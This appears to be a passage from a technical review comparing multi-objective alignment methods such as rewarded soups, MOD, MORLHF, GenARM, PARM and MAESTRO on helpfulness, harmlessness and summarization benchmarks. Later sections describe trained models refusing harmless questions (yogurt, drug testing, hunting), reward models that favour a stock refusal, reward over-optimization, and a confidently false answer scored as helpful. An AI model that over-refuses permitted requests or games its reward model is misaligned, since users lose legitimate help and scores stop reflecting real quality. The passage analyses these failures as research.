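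This looks like a problem of scale. The linear utilities use rescaled scores, but Kong and colleagues don't mention rescaling the rewards before MORLHF training. If the raw OpenAssistant scores vary much more than the quality scores, a 20% weight is enough for them to dominate the sum that PPO maximizes. MORLHF would then be optimizing a different balance from the one used to evaluate it.

Differences in reward scale affect RS and MOD less because each expert trains on only one reward. In theory, a reward with a larger scale can still move its expert further from the reference model and give that expert more influence on MOD's mixture, but the KL limit in training restricts how far any expert can move in practice.

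Without the five weightings, the mean linear utilities would be 0.727 for MORLHF, 0.695 for MOD and 0.689 for RS. This is again arithmetic on the published table, and the five weightings were chosen after the results were known, so it doesn't show that MORLHF is better at summaries. But it shows that MORLHF's last place is weak evidence about retraining in general. A developer who standardized the rewards first might get a different order.

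### Where retraining helps on HH-RLHF

On dialogue, MORLHF has a higher linear utility than both RS and MOD at 19 of the 21 weightings, so its lead doesn't depend on a few runs. The two exceptions put all the weight on one objective, either humor or harmlessness.

The size of the lead depends on the objectives. The next table shows the average lead for each pair of objectives, over the four weightings that mix those two and give the third no weight.

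| Objectives | MORLHF's lead over RS | MORLHF's lead over MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness, humor | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Harmlessness and humor were the pair that conflicted least in Shi and colleagues' experiments, and retraining gains almost nothing on them in the re-run. It gains much more on the two pairs that include helpfulness. Rame and colleagues reported the same pattern for image captions, where RS did best against MORLHF when the rewards were similar. The re-run is better evidence for their claim than their own assistant experiment because it uses language models and objectives that conflict. Each MORLHF model had only one run, but the 12 models behind the table were trained separately and all did better.

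The pattern is the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found. In their tests, MOD fell behind MORLHF when trading off harmlessness against humor, but not when trading off helpfulness against harmlessness. Both groups used Llama 2 7B and the same three reward models. Shi and colleagues may have undertrained their MORLHF models, which would hide MORLHF's advantage on the harder pairs but wouldn't explain why it did well on the easiest pair.

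The two groups' results also differ on RS and MOD. In Shi and colleagues' tests, MOD had the higher weighted score in seven of ten three-way mixtures. Kong and colleagues tested six weightings that mix all three objectives, and RS scored higher at all six, by 0.002 to 0.012. Over all 21 of their weightings, RS led at 11 and MOD at 10. MOD's advantage on dialogue therefore didn't hold with a new set of experts, even with the same base model and scorers.

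### RS and MORLHF in two other papers

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran RS and MORLHF on newer and smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B for Reddit summaries and Qwen3-4B for HH-RLHF. It shows the baselines only as plotted curves and leaves out some of the MORLHF results because of the cost, so its results can't be used to rank the two methods. It does not include MOD as a baseline.

The paper reports that RS follows much the same path as the paper's own method, which changes steadily as w changes. The two perform about equally well when trading the usual summary score against the OpenAssistant score, with RS slightly ahead on the summary score. Merging therefore seems to work outside Llama 2, at least on these tasks.

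He et al. tested RS at 11 weightings and MORLHF at five, and give numbers for both. They used Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with the same reward models as Kong et al.

| Objectives | Score | RS | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Hypervolume | 8.905 | 9.047 |
| | Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Mean distance between points | 1.015 | 1.110 |
| Helpfulness, humor | Hypervolume | 6.100 | 6.769 |
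| | Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mean distance between points | 1.005 | 1.057 |

MORLHF has a larger hypervolume than RS on both pairs, by 1.6% with harmlessness and 11% with humor. It also scores higher on Kong and colleagues' linear utilities for both pairs, again with a larger gap on humor. MORLHF had the larger hypervolume with fewer than half as many weightings as RS, even though extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it.

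He and colleagues give no error estimates for these figures. The spread in Lee and colleagues' repeated RS runs gives a rough estimate of the noise. By that estimate, the lead on humor is well outside the noise, but the lead on harmlessness might not be.

The distance between points measures how varied the models are, but comparing the two methods this way is unfair because MORLHF has fewer points in the middle. Its five weightings are 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. If both methods' points lay on the same straight line, spaced in proportion to their weights, MORLHF's mean distance would be 20% larger. It is actually 9% larger on harmlessness and 5% larger on humor.

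Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the models matches the order of the requested weights. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RS's 0.96 on harmlessness means one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order, compared with nine in the Bone Soups experiments, which used the same base model and reward models. Those nine pairs were the clearest evidence for MOD over RS in that comparison, but they now seem to come more from one set of experts than from merging itself.

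## Tests on safety data with other experts and decoders

Most of the experts discussed so far were Llama 2 models trained with PPO. With Kong and colleagues' experts of this kind, RS and MOD performed almost equally on BeaverTails. In other tests, the experts were Alpaca-7B models trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, and MOD's hypervolume was 29% larger than RS's.

Four groups ran these tests, each in a paper proposing its own decoder. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) guides a frozen language model with one small reward model per objective. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the preference weights as input, and *UniARM* (Xie and colleagues) changes that model's internal design. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate reward models but trains them differently.

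### Rewards for single tokens

An ordinary reward model scores a complete response, but a decoder has to choose the next token before the rest of the response exists. Some decoders apply the reward model to the unfinished text, although it was trained only on complete responses. Others generate a continuation for every candidate token and score the resulting responses, which is slow. Xu and colleagues timed one such decoder at 131 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for GenARM.

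GenARM avoids the problem by using a language model, π_r, as the reward model. The reward of a response is its log-probability under π_r, which is a sum over tokens:

R(x, y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Training uses the familiar pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ( β_r · [ log π_r(y⁺|x) − log π_r(y⁻|x) ] )

This is the DPO loss without the reference model, and β_r only sets the scale of the reward. In principle, limiting rewards to log-probabilities loses nothing, because subtracting the right constant for each request turns any reward into a log-probability without changing which response is better.

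To write a response, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each token s by the reward models' probabilities, raised to weighted powers:

π_base(s) × π_r1(s)^(w₁/β) × π_r2(s)^(w₂/β) × …

A smaller β strengthens the guidance. Suppose the base model gives the three openings from the hacking example, "comply", "refuse" and "help safely", probabilities of (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models give them (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) and (0.05, 0.60, 0.35), the same numbers as the two experts earlier. With equal weights and β = 1, the result is about (0.46, 0.08, 0.46), so the base model's preference for compliance still affects the result. With β = 0.5, it is about (0.31, 0.05, 0.64).

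MOD has no separate factor for the base model, because a full expert already contains it. Both decoders lead to the same model in theory, and both take the shortcut of choosing token by token.

Keeping the reward separate from the base model lets developers use a reward model much smaller than the model it guides and change β without retraining anything. But generating each token requires one pass through the base model and one through each reward model.

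The separation isn't complete, however. Lin and colleagues start GenARM's reward models from Alpaca-7B, which is also the model these reward models guide. Before any training, such a reward model would repeat the base model's probabilities, and at β = 1 the decoder would square them. The base probabilities above would become (0.78, 0.02, 0.20). Part of the guidance may therefore only raise the probability of tokens the base model already favors, which matters if the decoder samples tokens.

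### GenARM against RS and MORLHF

Xu and colleagues trained all their models from Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. The RS experts used DPO, and MORLHF used reinforcement learning on weighted sums of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's on 500 prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Each model's score was its share of wins plus half its share of ties.

The results are reported as curves. GenARM's front is better than RS's and about level with MORLHF's, which would put MORLHF ahead of RS as well. That agrees with the HH-RLHF results from Kong and colleagues and from He and colleagues. The baselines did not include MOD.

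The comparison with RS is less even than it looks. Write c for the power to which the decoder raises a reward model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues kept

c_helpful + 0.2 · c_harmless = 1

and varied c_helpful from 0 to 1. At the harmless end of the curve, c_harmless is therefore 5. In the example, the harmlessness reward model alone with c = 1 gives (0.15, 0.31, 0.54), so the likeliest opening is "help safely". With c = 5 it gives (0.00, 0.83, 0.17), and the likeliest opening is a refusal. Shen and colleagues prove the general point that, as the power grows, the decoder ends up choosing whichever token the reward model ranks first.

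RS had no such control. Its proportions summed to 1, so no merge could be more cautious than the harmlessness expert itself. Moving a merge further from the reference model, as Bone Soups does, could strengthen it in a similar way. GenARM's advantage over RS could come partly from this extra strength.

### The scores on PKU-SafeRLHF

Lin and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for training and 1,500 for testing. They trained two DPO experts and combined them using RS and, separately, MOD. Two public reward models from the BeaverTails project scored the answers at 11 weightings. UniARM uses the same experimental design but limits answers to 512 tokens instead of 1,024.

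Each pair of numbers in the table is hypervolume and mean inner product. None of the RS or MOD figures is copied from an earlier paper.

| Test | Base model | Expert training | Scorer | RS | MOD | MORLHF | Origin of the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (GenARM) | Alpaca-7B | DPO; RL for MORLHF | GPT-4 | curve only | not run | curve only | own runs |
| Lin and colleagues (PARM) | Alpaca-7B | DPO, learning rate 5e-4, β = 0.01 | BeaverTails reward models | 69.79 / 1.40 | 89.96 / 2.15 | not run | own runs |
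| Xie and colleagues (UniARM) | Alpaca-7B | same as PARM | same as PARM | 68.54 / 1.61 | 88.73 / 2.36 | not run | apparently a re-run of PARM's recipe |
| Shen and colleagues (LLMdoctor) | Alpaca-7B for the RS experts | DPO, learning rate 5e-4, β = 0.01 for RS; PPO for MORLHF | GPT-4o, 1 to 10 | curve only | curve only | curve only | described as own runs |

MOD leads RS by 0.75 in mean inner product in both PARM and UniARM. MOD and RS use the same single expert at each of the two extreme weightings, so the whole gap comes from the other nine weightings, where it averages about 0.92 points.

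The gap between RS and MOD is nearly the same in both papers. From PARM to UniARM, the inner products of RS and MOD both rise by 0.21, and their hypervolumes fall by 1.25 and 1.23. Since RS and MOD share experts, a change in the experts or in the length limit would affect both. The second test shows that the gap is repeatable with this recipe, but not whether another recipe would produce the same gap, so the two papers are best counted as one result.

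Whether MOD or GenARM does better depends on the measure. GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD in both papers (99.34 in PARM and 97.68 in UniARM) but a lower inner product (0.80 and 1.78). Lin and colleagues describe GenARM's points as clustered, with gaps between them. GenARM therefore reaches good trade-offs but doesn't reliably give them to users who ask for them.

GenARM's inner product also more than doubled from PARM to UniARM, although both papers list the same training settings for it. It is below RS's in PARM but above it in UniARM. The increase of 0.98 is larger than the gap between RS and MOD, so a single run of this test can be misleading.

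The inner products add raw scores, which gives harmlessness more influence than its nominal weight. On one of UniARM's example prompts, harmlessness scores range from about −23 to 19 and helpfulness scores from about −5 to 8. If the average scores differ in range in a similar way, an inner product with equal weights mostly measures harmlessness.

LLMdoctor adds little to the ranking of the three methods. To find which tokens matter, Shen and colleagues prompt the same model to act as a careful assistant and then as a lazy one. Tokens whose probability differs most between the two prompts get a reward, positive in a preferred answer and negative in a rejected one. A small model trained on these rewards then guides the frozen base model, much as in GenARM.

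The LLMdoctor front beats those of RS, MORLHF and MOD, but the paper gives no hypervolumes or inner products. It describes seven weightings across the full range in steps of 0.2, although steps of that size give only six. It also lists a learning rate of 5e-4 for the RS experts but 5e-6 among the settings common to all baselines.

Another table in LLMdoctor raises doubts about how independent its baselines are. It covers seven pairings of older methods on HH-RLHF that Xu and colleagues had already reported in GenARM. Both papers give win and tie rates to 0.01 of a percentage point, yet all 14 rates in LLMdoctor differ from the earlier figures by an exact multiple of 0.1, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. The table doesn't include RS, MORLHF or MOD, but it is a reason not to treat LLMdoctor as separate confirmation of any result in GenARM.

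### Small models guiding larger ones

Lin and colleagues also tested a variant of MOD in which small experts guide a large frozen model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 7-billion-parameter models guided Alpaca-65B. On HH-RLHF, 1.1-billion-parameter models guided Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 weightings of the helpfulness, harmlessness and humor objectives.

| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
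| PKU-SafeRLHF, 65B base | MOD variant | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| HH-RLHF, 7B base | MOD variant | 42.92 | 0.92 |
| | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |

On the safety data, GenARM again has the larger hypervolume and MOD has the higher inner product. On HH-RLHF the two are nearly equal, so it made almost no difference there whether the small models were DPO experts or reward models. PARM, which trains one model for all the weightings, has nearly twice the hypervolume of either. It also takes only 39 seconds for 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM and 59 for the MOD variant.

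### Do the training settings explain RS's position?

RS approximates MOD well only when the experts stay close to the reference model. The experts in these tests may have moved too far from it, which is plausible given their settings.

DPO's gradient on a pair of answers becomes small once β·Δ is large, where Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The gradient is proportional to σ(−β·Δ), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, this factor falls to 0.12 by the time Δ reaches 20. With β = 0.01, it is still 0.45 when Δ is 20 and doesn't fall to 0.12 until Δ reaches 200.

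If both answers are 100 tokens long, a Δ of 200 could mean that training makes every token of the preferred answer 2.7 times as likely and divides the probability of every token of the rejected one by 2.7. A Δ of 20 would need changes of only about 10% per token. Training won't necessarily reach 200, since one pass over 8,000 pairs in batches of 32 is only 250 updates. But the learning rate of 5e-4 is 100 times the one in LLMdoctor's common settings, so each update can be large.

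The low β seems to come from GenARM, because Lin and colleagues trained the DPO experts with the settings they used for GenARM's reward models. GenARM's loss has no reference model, so 0.01 is only a scale there, but in DPO it sets how strongly training holds the expert to the reference model. Xu and colleagues used the same learning rate but a β of 0.1 when they trained a DPO model on HH-RLHF.

MOD is less exposed to this problem because its derivation doesn't depend on the experts being close together. If distance between the experts is the cause, a looser β should hurt RS more than MOD, and the scores fit that prediction.

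That explanation is still only plausible. PARM and UniARM each use one set of training settings for RS and MOD. LLMdoctor's sensitivity tests vary its own reward threshold and guidance strength, not the training of the baseline experts. Zhou and colleagues came closest to a test by merging DPO experts trained at two penalty strengths, but without a MOD baseline, their results can't show whether the gap grew as the penalty weakened. Someone could settle the question with little compute by training the same two experts at several learning rates and values of β, then running RS and MOD on each pair.

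The way the merge handles low-rank adapters could matter as well. An adapter stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, B·A. A proper half-and-half merge averages the products:

½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

If the code averages the thin matrices first and multiplies afterward, it gets

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

This halves each expert's contribution and adds two products that neither expert trained. PARM describes RS as weighting the models in parameter space, which fits either calculation. If the merge used the second one, RS would look worse than it is.

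### Merges that work at the same learning rate

PARM itself provides some evidence about merging, because it turns out to be a form of weight averaging. Its adapter has a small square matrix W between B and A. Part of the adapter is the same for every user. In the rest, a linear layer computes W from the preference weights:

W(w) = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂

Nothing else depends on w, and the weights sum to 1, so the parameters of the whole reward model satisfy

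θ(w) = w₁θ(1, 0) + w₂θ(0, 1)

This is the rewarded soups formula, applied to two reward models instead of two experts. At each training step, PARM draws a random w, forms the merged reward model and reduces the w-weighted sum of the two preference losses. It therefore trains the points between the two ends, while RS trains only the ends, so the points between them are not guaranteed to work.

UniARM's effective parameters also move along a straight line between two end models, because it scales and shifts the output of each adapted layer by amounts that depend linearly on w. Xie and colleagues nonetheless present it as an alternative to combining matrices.

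| Method | Hypervolume in PARM | Inner product in PARM | Hypervolume in UniARM | Inner product in UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

PARM uses the same learning rate and β_r (0.01) as the RS experts, so these settings don't rule out a good merge when training is designed for it. RS's weakness may be better explained by its experts being trained separately, with nothing to keep them compatible. The Bone Soups results also suggest this, since its experts merged better after training on mixtures of the rewards.

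The comparison is confounded, however, because PARM trains for two epochs and the RS experts for one, and because PARM's base model also contributes to every token. The two ends of PARM's line share B and A, so in each adapted weight matrix they can differ only through a 4-by-4 matrix. This gives them much less freedom to diverge than two full adapters have.

UniARM's lead calls for further caution because, according to the paper, public reward models label its training pairs and models of the same kind score the results. UniARM also trains on an overall label computed from the weighted scores. Without this label, its hypervolume drops from 129.16 to 123.53, still well above PARM's. Some of the remaining lead could come from training on labels from the same kind of model that scores the results.

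A method with good average scores can still change its behavior abruptly as the weights shift. Xie and colleagues show PARM's and UniARM's answers to "How can I vandalize my classroom?" With a 50% weight on helpfulness, PARM still suggests ways to do it and scores −36 on harmlessness. At 40% it suggests rearranging the furniture and adding plants (−6), and at 30% it refuses (16). UniARM's scores at the same weights are −16, 6 and 9. Its answer at 50% warns against vandalism but then offers pranks, so the smoother scores don't necessarily mean a better answer. The example also comes from the group promoting UniARM.

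### When the labels conflict

PKU-SafeRLHF may be a particularly hard dataset for merging because both experts train on the same pairs of answers, but with separate labels. The experts learn the same preference when the labels agree and opposite preferences when they conflict.

Let a be the change in parameters that comes from the agreeing pairs and c the change that comes from the conflicting ones. While the changes are small, flipping a label reverses the direction of its push, so the experts end up near

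θ₁ = θ₀ + a + c

θ₂ = θ₀ + a − c

where θ₀ is the reference model. The distance between them is twice the length of c, so only the conflicting pairs drive the experts apart. Since the gap between RS and MOD grows with the square of that distance, halving c would cut it to about a quarter.

Removing conflicting pairs from the training data should therefore make merging safer. But on this dataset, the experts learn the trade-off from those same pairs, so removing all of them would leave c = 0 and two identical experts. The user's choice of w would then have no effect.

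Merging has a second drawback, which MOD shares. A half-and-half merge of the two experts is θ₀ + a, so the effects of the conflicting pairs cancel completely. MORLHF and MODPO can favor a refusal over the hacking advice at equal weights, because they use the size of the reward differences. A single label records only which answer was preferred, so early in training the conflicting pairs change the two experts by equal amounts in opposite directions. The merge keeps the reference model's preference, even if that was for the hacking advice.

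## What happens when the reward model or the judge changes

Most of the scores so far come from the same reward models that trained the experts. Kong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, because a method can score higher by fitting its outputs to the reward model without giving better answers. The ranking of RS, MORLHF and MOD would hold if all three did this to the same degree, but that isn't guaranteed.

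### Over-optimization

Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, so they make mistakes. A language model that trains against a reward model for long enough produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization. Studying it requires some estimate of the correct scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up from Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model provides these scores in place of human labelers. A smaller proxy reward model learns from the gold model's choices, and the language model trains only on the proxy's scores. The researchers score the language model's responses with both reward models.

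*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion, and ran PPO for 15 epochs. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the proxy and gold scores as the measure of over-optimization.

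The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness are partly protected from reward overoptimization because many of their PPO runs last a single epoch and the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *PIRA* (2025) lists such limits as one of two main remedies, the other being sturdier reward models, such as ensembles. However, the usual dialogue reward models are much smaller than the language models they train, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduce overoptimization.

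In theory, over-optimization should affect MORLHF and MOD equally, because mixing perfect experts gives the same model as a perfect MORLHF run, including the effects of the reward models' mistakes. Suppose the helpfulness reward model overrates a stock phrase, so that the helpfulness expert uses it with probability 0.40 while the harmlessness expert keeps it at the reference model's 0.01. At equal weights, MOD scores the phrase √(0.40 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06 and everything else √(0.60 × 0.99) ≈ 0.77, which gives the phrase a probability of about 0.08. A perfect MORLHF run would give the same probability, and RS should give a similar one as long as the experts are close together.

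Real training could favor either MORLHF or the methods that combine single-objective experts, RS and MOD. MORLHF scores its own responses on both rewards at once, so it can find text that both reward models overrate, while training on a single reward gives no incentive to find such text. But an expert for RS or MOD has no second reward to limit over-optimization of the first, which may have hurt the factuality expert in the Bone Soups experiments. *PIRA* also mentions weight averaging as a remedy, but for reward models rather than policies, so it doesn't show that RS is safer.

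### Five seeds and a new method

Lee and colleagues ran the most useful test of changing the scorer. They propose MAESTRO, a single model that takes the preference weights, w, in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." PPO trains it on the weighted sum of rewards, with w varying from prompt to prompt. During training, a second procedure shifts the choice of w toward values where the model currently does worst.

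The next table gives mean scores over five seeds, using the same standard reward models that were used to train the methods. The assistant prompts come from BeaverTails. "Worst" is a method's lowest linear utility across the weightings, and "spread" is the difference between its highest and lowest.

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | RS | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
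| | Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Humor, helpfulness | RS | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| | Bone Soups | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 4.55 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 2.31 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Summary quality, faithfulness | RS | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
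| | Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
| | MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

Bone Soups leads RS on hypervolume, inner product and worst-case utility. On harmlessness, its lead in inner product is about seven times the standard deviation across seeds, so the advantage of mixed-reward experts is real under these scorers. But the advantage depends on the main share. Lee and colleagues found that the Bone Soups front collapsed when the share was 0.6 instead of 0.7.

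MORLHF is missing from the five-seed results. The paper plots MORLHF's fronts and reports that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them, but gives no MORLHF scores and doesn't rank MORLHF against RS. The experiments don't include MOD.

MAESTRO's lead comes from the mixed weightings. Adding "worst" and "spread" gives each method's utility at its best weighting, where RS scores higher: 2.33 against MAESTRO's 1.92 on harmlessness and helpfulness, and 2.35 against 2.19 on humor and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues note that utility is far higher at the two ends of the weighting range than in the middle, so RS's best result almost certainly comes from an unmixed expert. MAESTRO is therefore better for a user who wants a balance, though someone who wants only one objective may be better off with the expert for it.

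### Which objectives really conflict

The summarization results are harder to interpret because the two objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues scored responses from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, then checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

| Data | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
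|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | humor, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | humor, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries | summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Reddit summaries | OpenAssistant score, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

Choosing a response that is one standard deviation more harmless lowers helpfulness by about 0.65 standard deviations, while choosing a summary that is one standard deviation more faithful lowers quality by only about 0.19 standard deviations. The trade-off for summaries is small enough that one good summary can satisfy almost everyone. When the OpenAssistant score replaced the usual quality score, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even the MORLHF models differed only slightly from one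 another.

A method can therefore win on summaries by writing better ones, without handling conflict between objectives well. The metrics can also rank methods differently on this task. Panacea, another single-model method that Lee and colleagues tested, had the highest inner product on summaries (0.67) but the smallest hypervolume (0.79). Bone Soups' largest lead over RS and MOD in its own tests was also on summaries, so that lead is weak evidence of how well it balances helpfulness against harmlessness.

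The correlations describe ordinary responses, and the trade-off among the best possible responses could be different. Noise in a reward model also pushes agreement toward 50%, whatever the model is supposed to measure, so part of the apparent independence on summaries may be due to noise.

Conflict also makes over-optimization more worrying in the middle of the curve. Put the harmlessness and helpfulness scores on the same scale, with a variance of 1 each, and suppose (the figure is invented) that a fifth of each variance is error, unrelated between the two reward models. With a correlation of −0.65, the equal-weight average has a variance of

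¼ × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.65) = 0.175

and the errors contribute

¼ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10

Averaging the two scores raises error's share of the variation from 20% to 57%. Responses that are better on one objective tend to be worse on the other, so the real differences between them mostly cancel in the average, but the errors don't.

MORLHF at equal weights trains directly on that average, while the experts behind RS and MOD each train on a cleaner signal. If PPO learns such errors more readily when they dominate the reward, MORLHF's middle models should lose the most when the scorer changes. This prediction comes from a toy calculation, but it is easy to test.

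### The same responses under new reward models

Lee and colleagues rescored the responses that every method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, using one held-out reward model per objective. The harmlessness model was Harmless-RewardModel, from Corrêa's Aira project. Since the responses stayed the same, any change in the methods' ranking comes from the reward models.

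MAESTRO's front remained outermost on both datasets. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models instead of the objectives they were meant to measure. This is plausible, since the method learns to produce responses with a requested score. But it already had the smallest hypervolume of any method in the five-seed results for this pair, so part of the gap existed before the scorer changed.

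It is less clear whether RS and MORLHF kept their order in this test. The paper shows the results only as plotted fronts, and its discussion covers MAESTRO at the top and Rewards-in-Context at the bottom. The RS and MORLHF fronts both stayed well outside that of Rewards-in-Context, so neither method seems to owe most of its score to the reward models used to train it. But in the tests by He and colleagues, MORLHF's hypervolume on this pair of objectives was only 1.6% higher than RS's, and a new scorer could easily erase or reverse a lead of that size.

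For MOD, the closest substitute for evidence from a changed reward model is its lead over RS in the safety tests with DPO experts, which were not trained on the reward models that scored them.

A held-out reward model also makes mistakes. Its training data and its mistakes differ from the first model's, so when the two disagree, someone has to read the responses to find out which is wrong. Lee and colleagues did this on HH-RLHF and found a fault in the harmlessness model used for training. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the trained models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original reward model gave these refusals a positive score, while the held-out model gave them a negative one.

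The fault affects every method in the comparison. On HH-RLHF, the half of each front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives under the new scorers. Earlier HH-RLHF results for RS, MORLHF and MOD, including those in Shi et al. and Bone Soups, used the same harmlessness model. Some of the harmlessness gains in those plots may therefore come from refusals to discuss harmless topics such as yogurt.

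### What a refusal scores

Lee and colleagues are only partly right to regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because they consider its prompts genuinely harmful and refusal the right answer. Their own example from BeaverTails asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. At equal weights, MAESTRO lists deer, turkey and other game, and adds a reminder about licenses and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so the refusal is hard to defend as the safer response.

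Kong and colleagues print responses to ten BeaverTails prompts. At least four of the prompts are harmless questions about drug testing, places to avoid on vacation, whether gun control laws are too strict, and whether it is safe to fire a gun in a city.

For five of the ten prompts, the response with the highest safety score was the same sentence: "Sorry, I cannot answer this question due to the content policy." Comparing its five scores shows how much the score depends on the request.

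| Request | Safety score of the stock refusal | Safety score of the most helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| What drug testing is | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Hacking a computer network | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Good curse words | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Buying weapons on the dark web | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Explosives that can destroy a car | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The refusal scores about the same everywhere, though slightly higher on drug testing than on explosives. "Most helpful" here means the response with the highest helpfulness score. For drug testing, that response was an ordinary explanation of urine, saliva and blood tests. It scored 0.12 lower on safety than a refusal, although it contained nothing unsafe.

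The best answers about vacations and about firing a gun in a city scored 0.91 and 0.87 on safety, more than any of these refusals, so refusing doesn't always score highest. But this scorer gives the stock refusal a fairly high score whatever the request, which makes refusing a low-risk choice for a model that can't tell which requests are harmful.

The helpfulness score counters the refusal's advantage on safety. A second, more balanced explanation of drug testing scored 0.63 on helpfulness and 0.75 on safety, while the refusal scored 0.27 and 0.81. The explanation has the higher linear utility unless the user puts more than about 86% of the weight on safety. Over-refusal should therefore mainly be a problem near the harmlessness end of the curve.

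How far a fault in the harmlessness score spreads depends on the method. In the BeaverTails tests by Kong and colleagues, MOD's output was still almost the same as the safety expert's when helpfulness had 40% of the weight. If that expert refuses harmless questions, a large share of MOD's users would get those refusals too. RS's output changed more gradually with the weights. MORLHF could in principle learn to refuse only harmful requests, because it trains on both scores for each response, but a faulty harmlessness score would still push it toward refusing everything.

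Part of the difficulty is that RS and MOD apply the same weights to every request. A question about yogurt is already safe, so the helpfulness expert could handle it alone. To estimate how much utility this loses, Kong and colleagues tried many merging proportions on each prompt and kept the best one for that prompt. With 40% of the weight on helpfulness, average utility on BeaverTails rose from 0.59 to 0.67. This overstates the possible gain, because taking the highest of many imperfect scores also selects for scoring errors.

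None of the fronts plotted for RS, MORLHF and MOD shows how often a model refuses harmless requests. Lee and colleagues give the yogurt example but no refusal rate. The average helpfulness score can't isolate excessive refusals, because it also falls when a model refuses correctly. A direct test would need only a set of harmless requests that sound risky and a count of refusals at each weighting.

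### A language-model judge

Kong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the three printed responses to each of the ten prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that its ratings agree closely with the reward models' scores.

The published ratings support this more for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Across the 30 responses, the correlation between the judge and the reward model is 0.85 for harmlessness and 0.53 for helpfulness. Much of the agreement on harmlessness comes from four openly dangerous answers, which both rated low. For the other 26, the judge's ratings range from 0.85 to 1.00, while the reward model's safety scores range from 0.28 to 0.91. On drug testing, the judge gave both explanations and the refusal a perfect 1.00 for harmlessness, so the refusal loses the safety advantage it had under the reward model.

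The reward model and the judge disagree most clearly on helpfulness for a response that falsely denied that people can buy weapons illegally on the dark web. The reward model gave it 0.82 for helpfulness and the judge gave it 0.30. A model trained on this reward could learn to give confident wrong answers, and the plotted helpfulness score would go up.

All 30 responses came from Evolutionary Soups, so the check can't show whether a different judge would change the order of RS, MORLHF and MOD. It also used one judge and ten prompts, and Kong and colleagues describe the check as only a partial answer to the problem. They leave a full human evaluation to later work.

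### When human raters disagree with GPT-4

In an early experiment, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), human raters reversed the ranking of merging and joint training. The experiment tested preferences about style instead of safety. A user chooses explanations for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone, which makes eight combinations.

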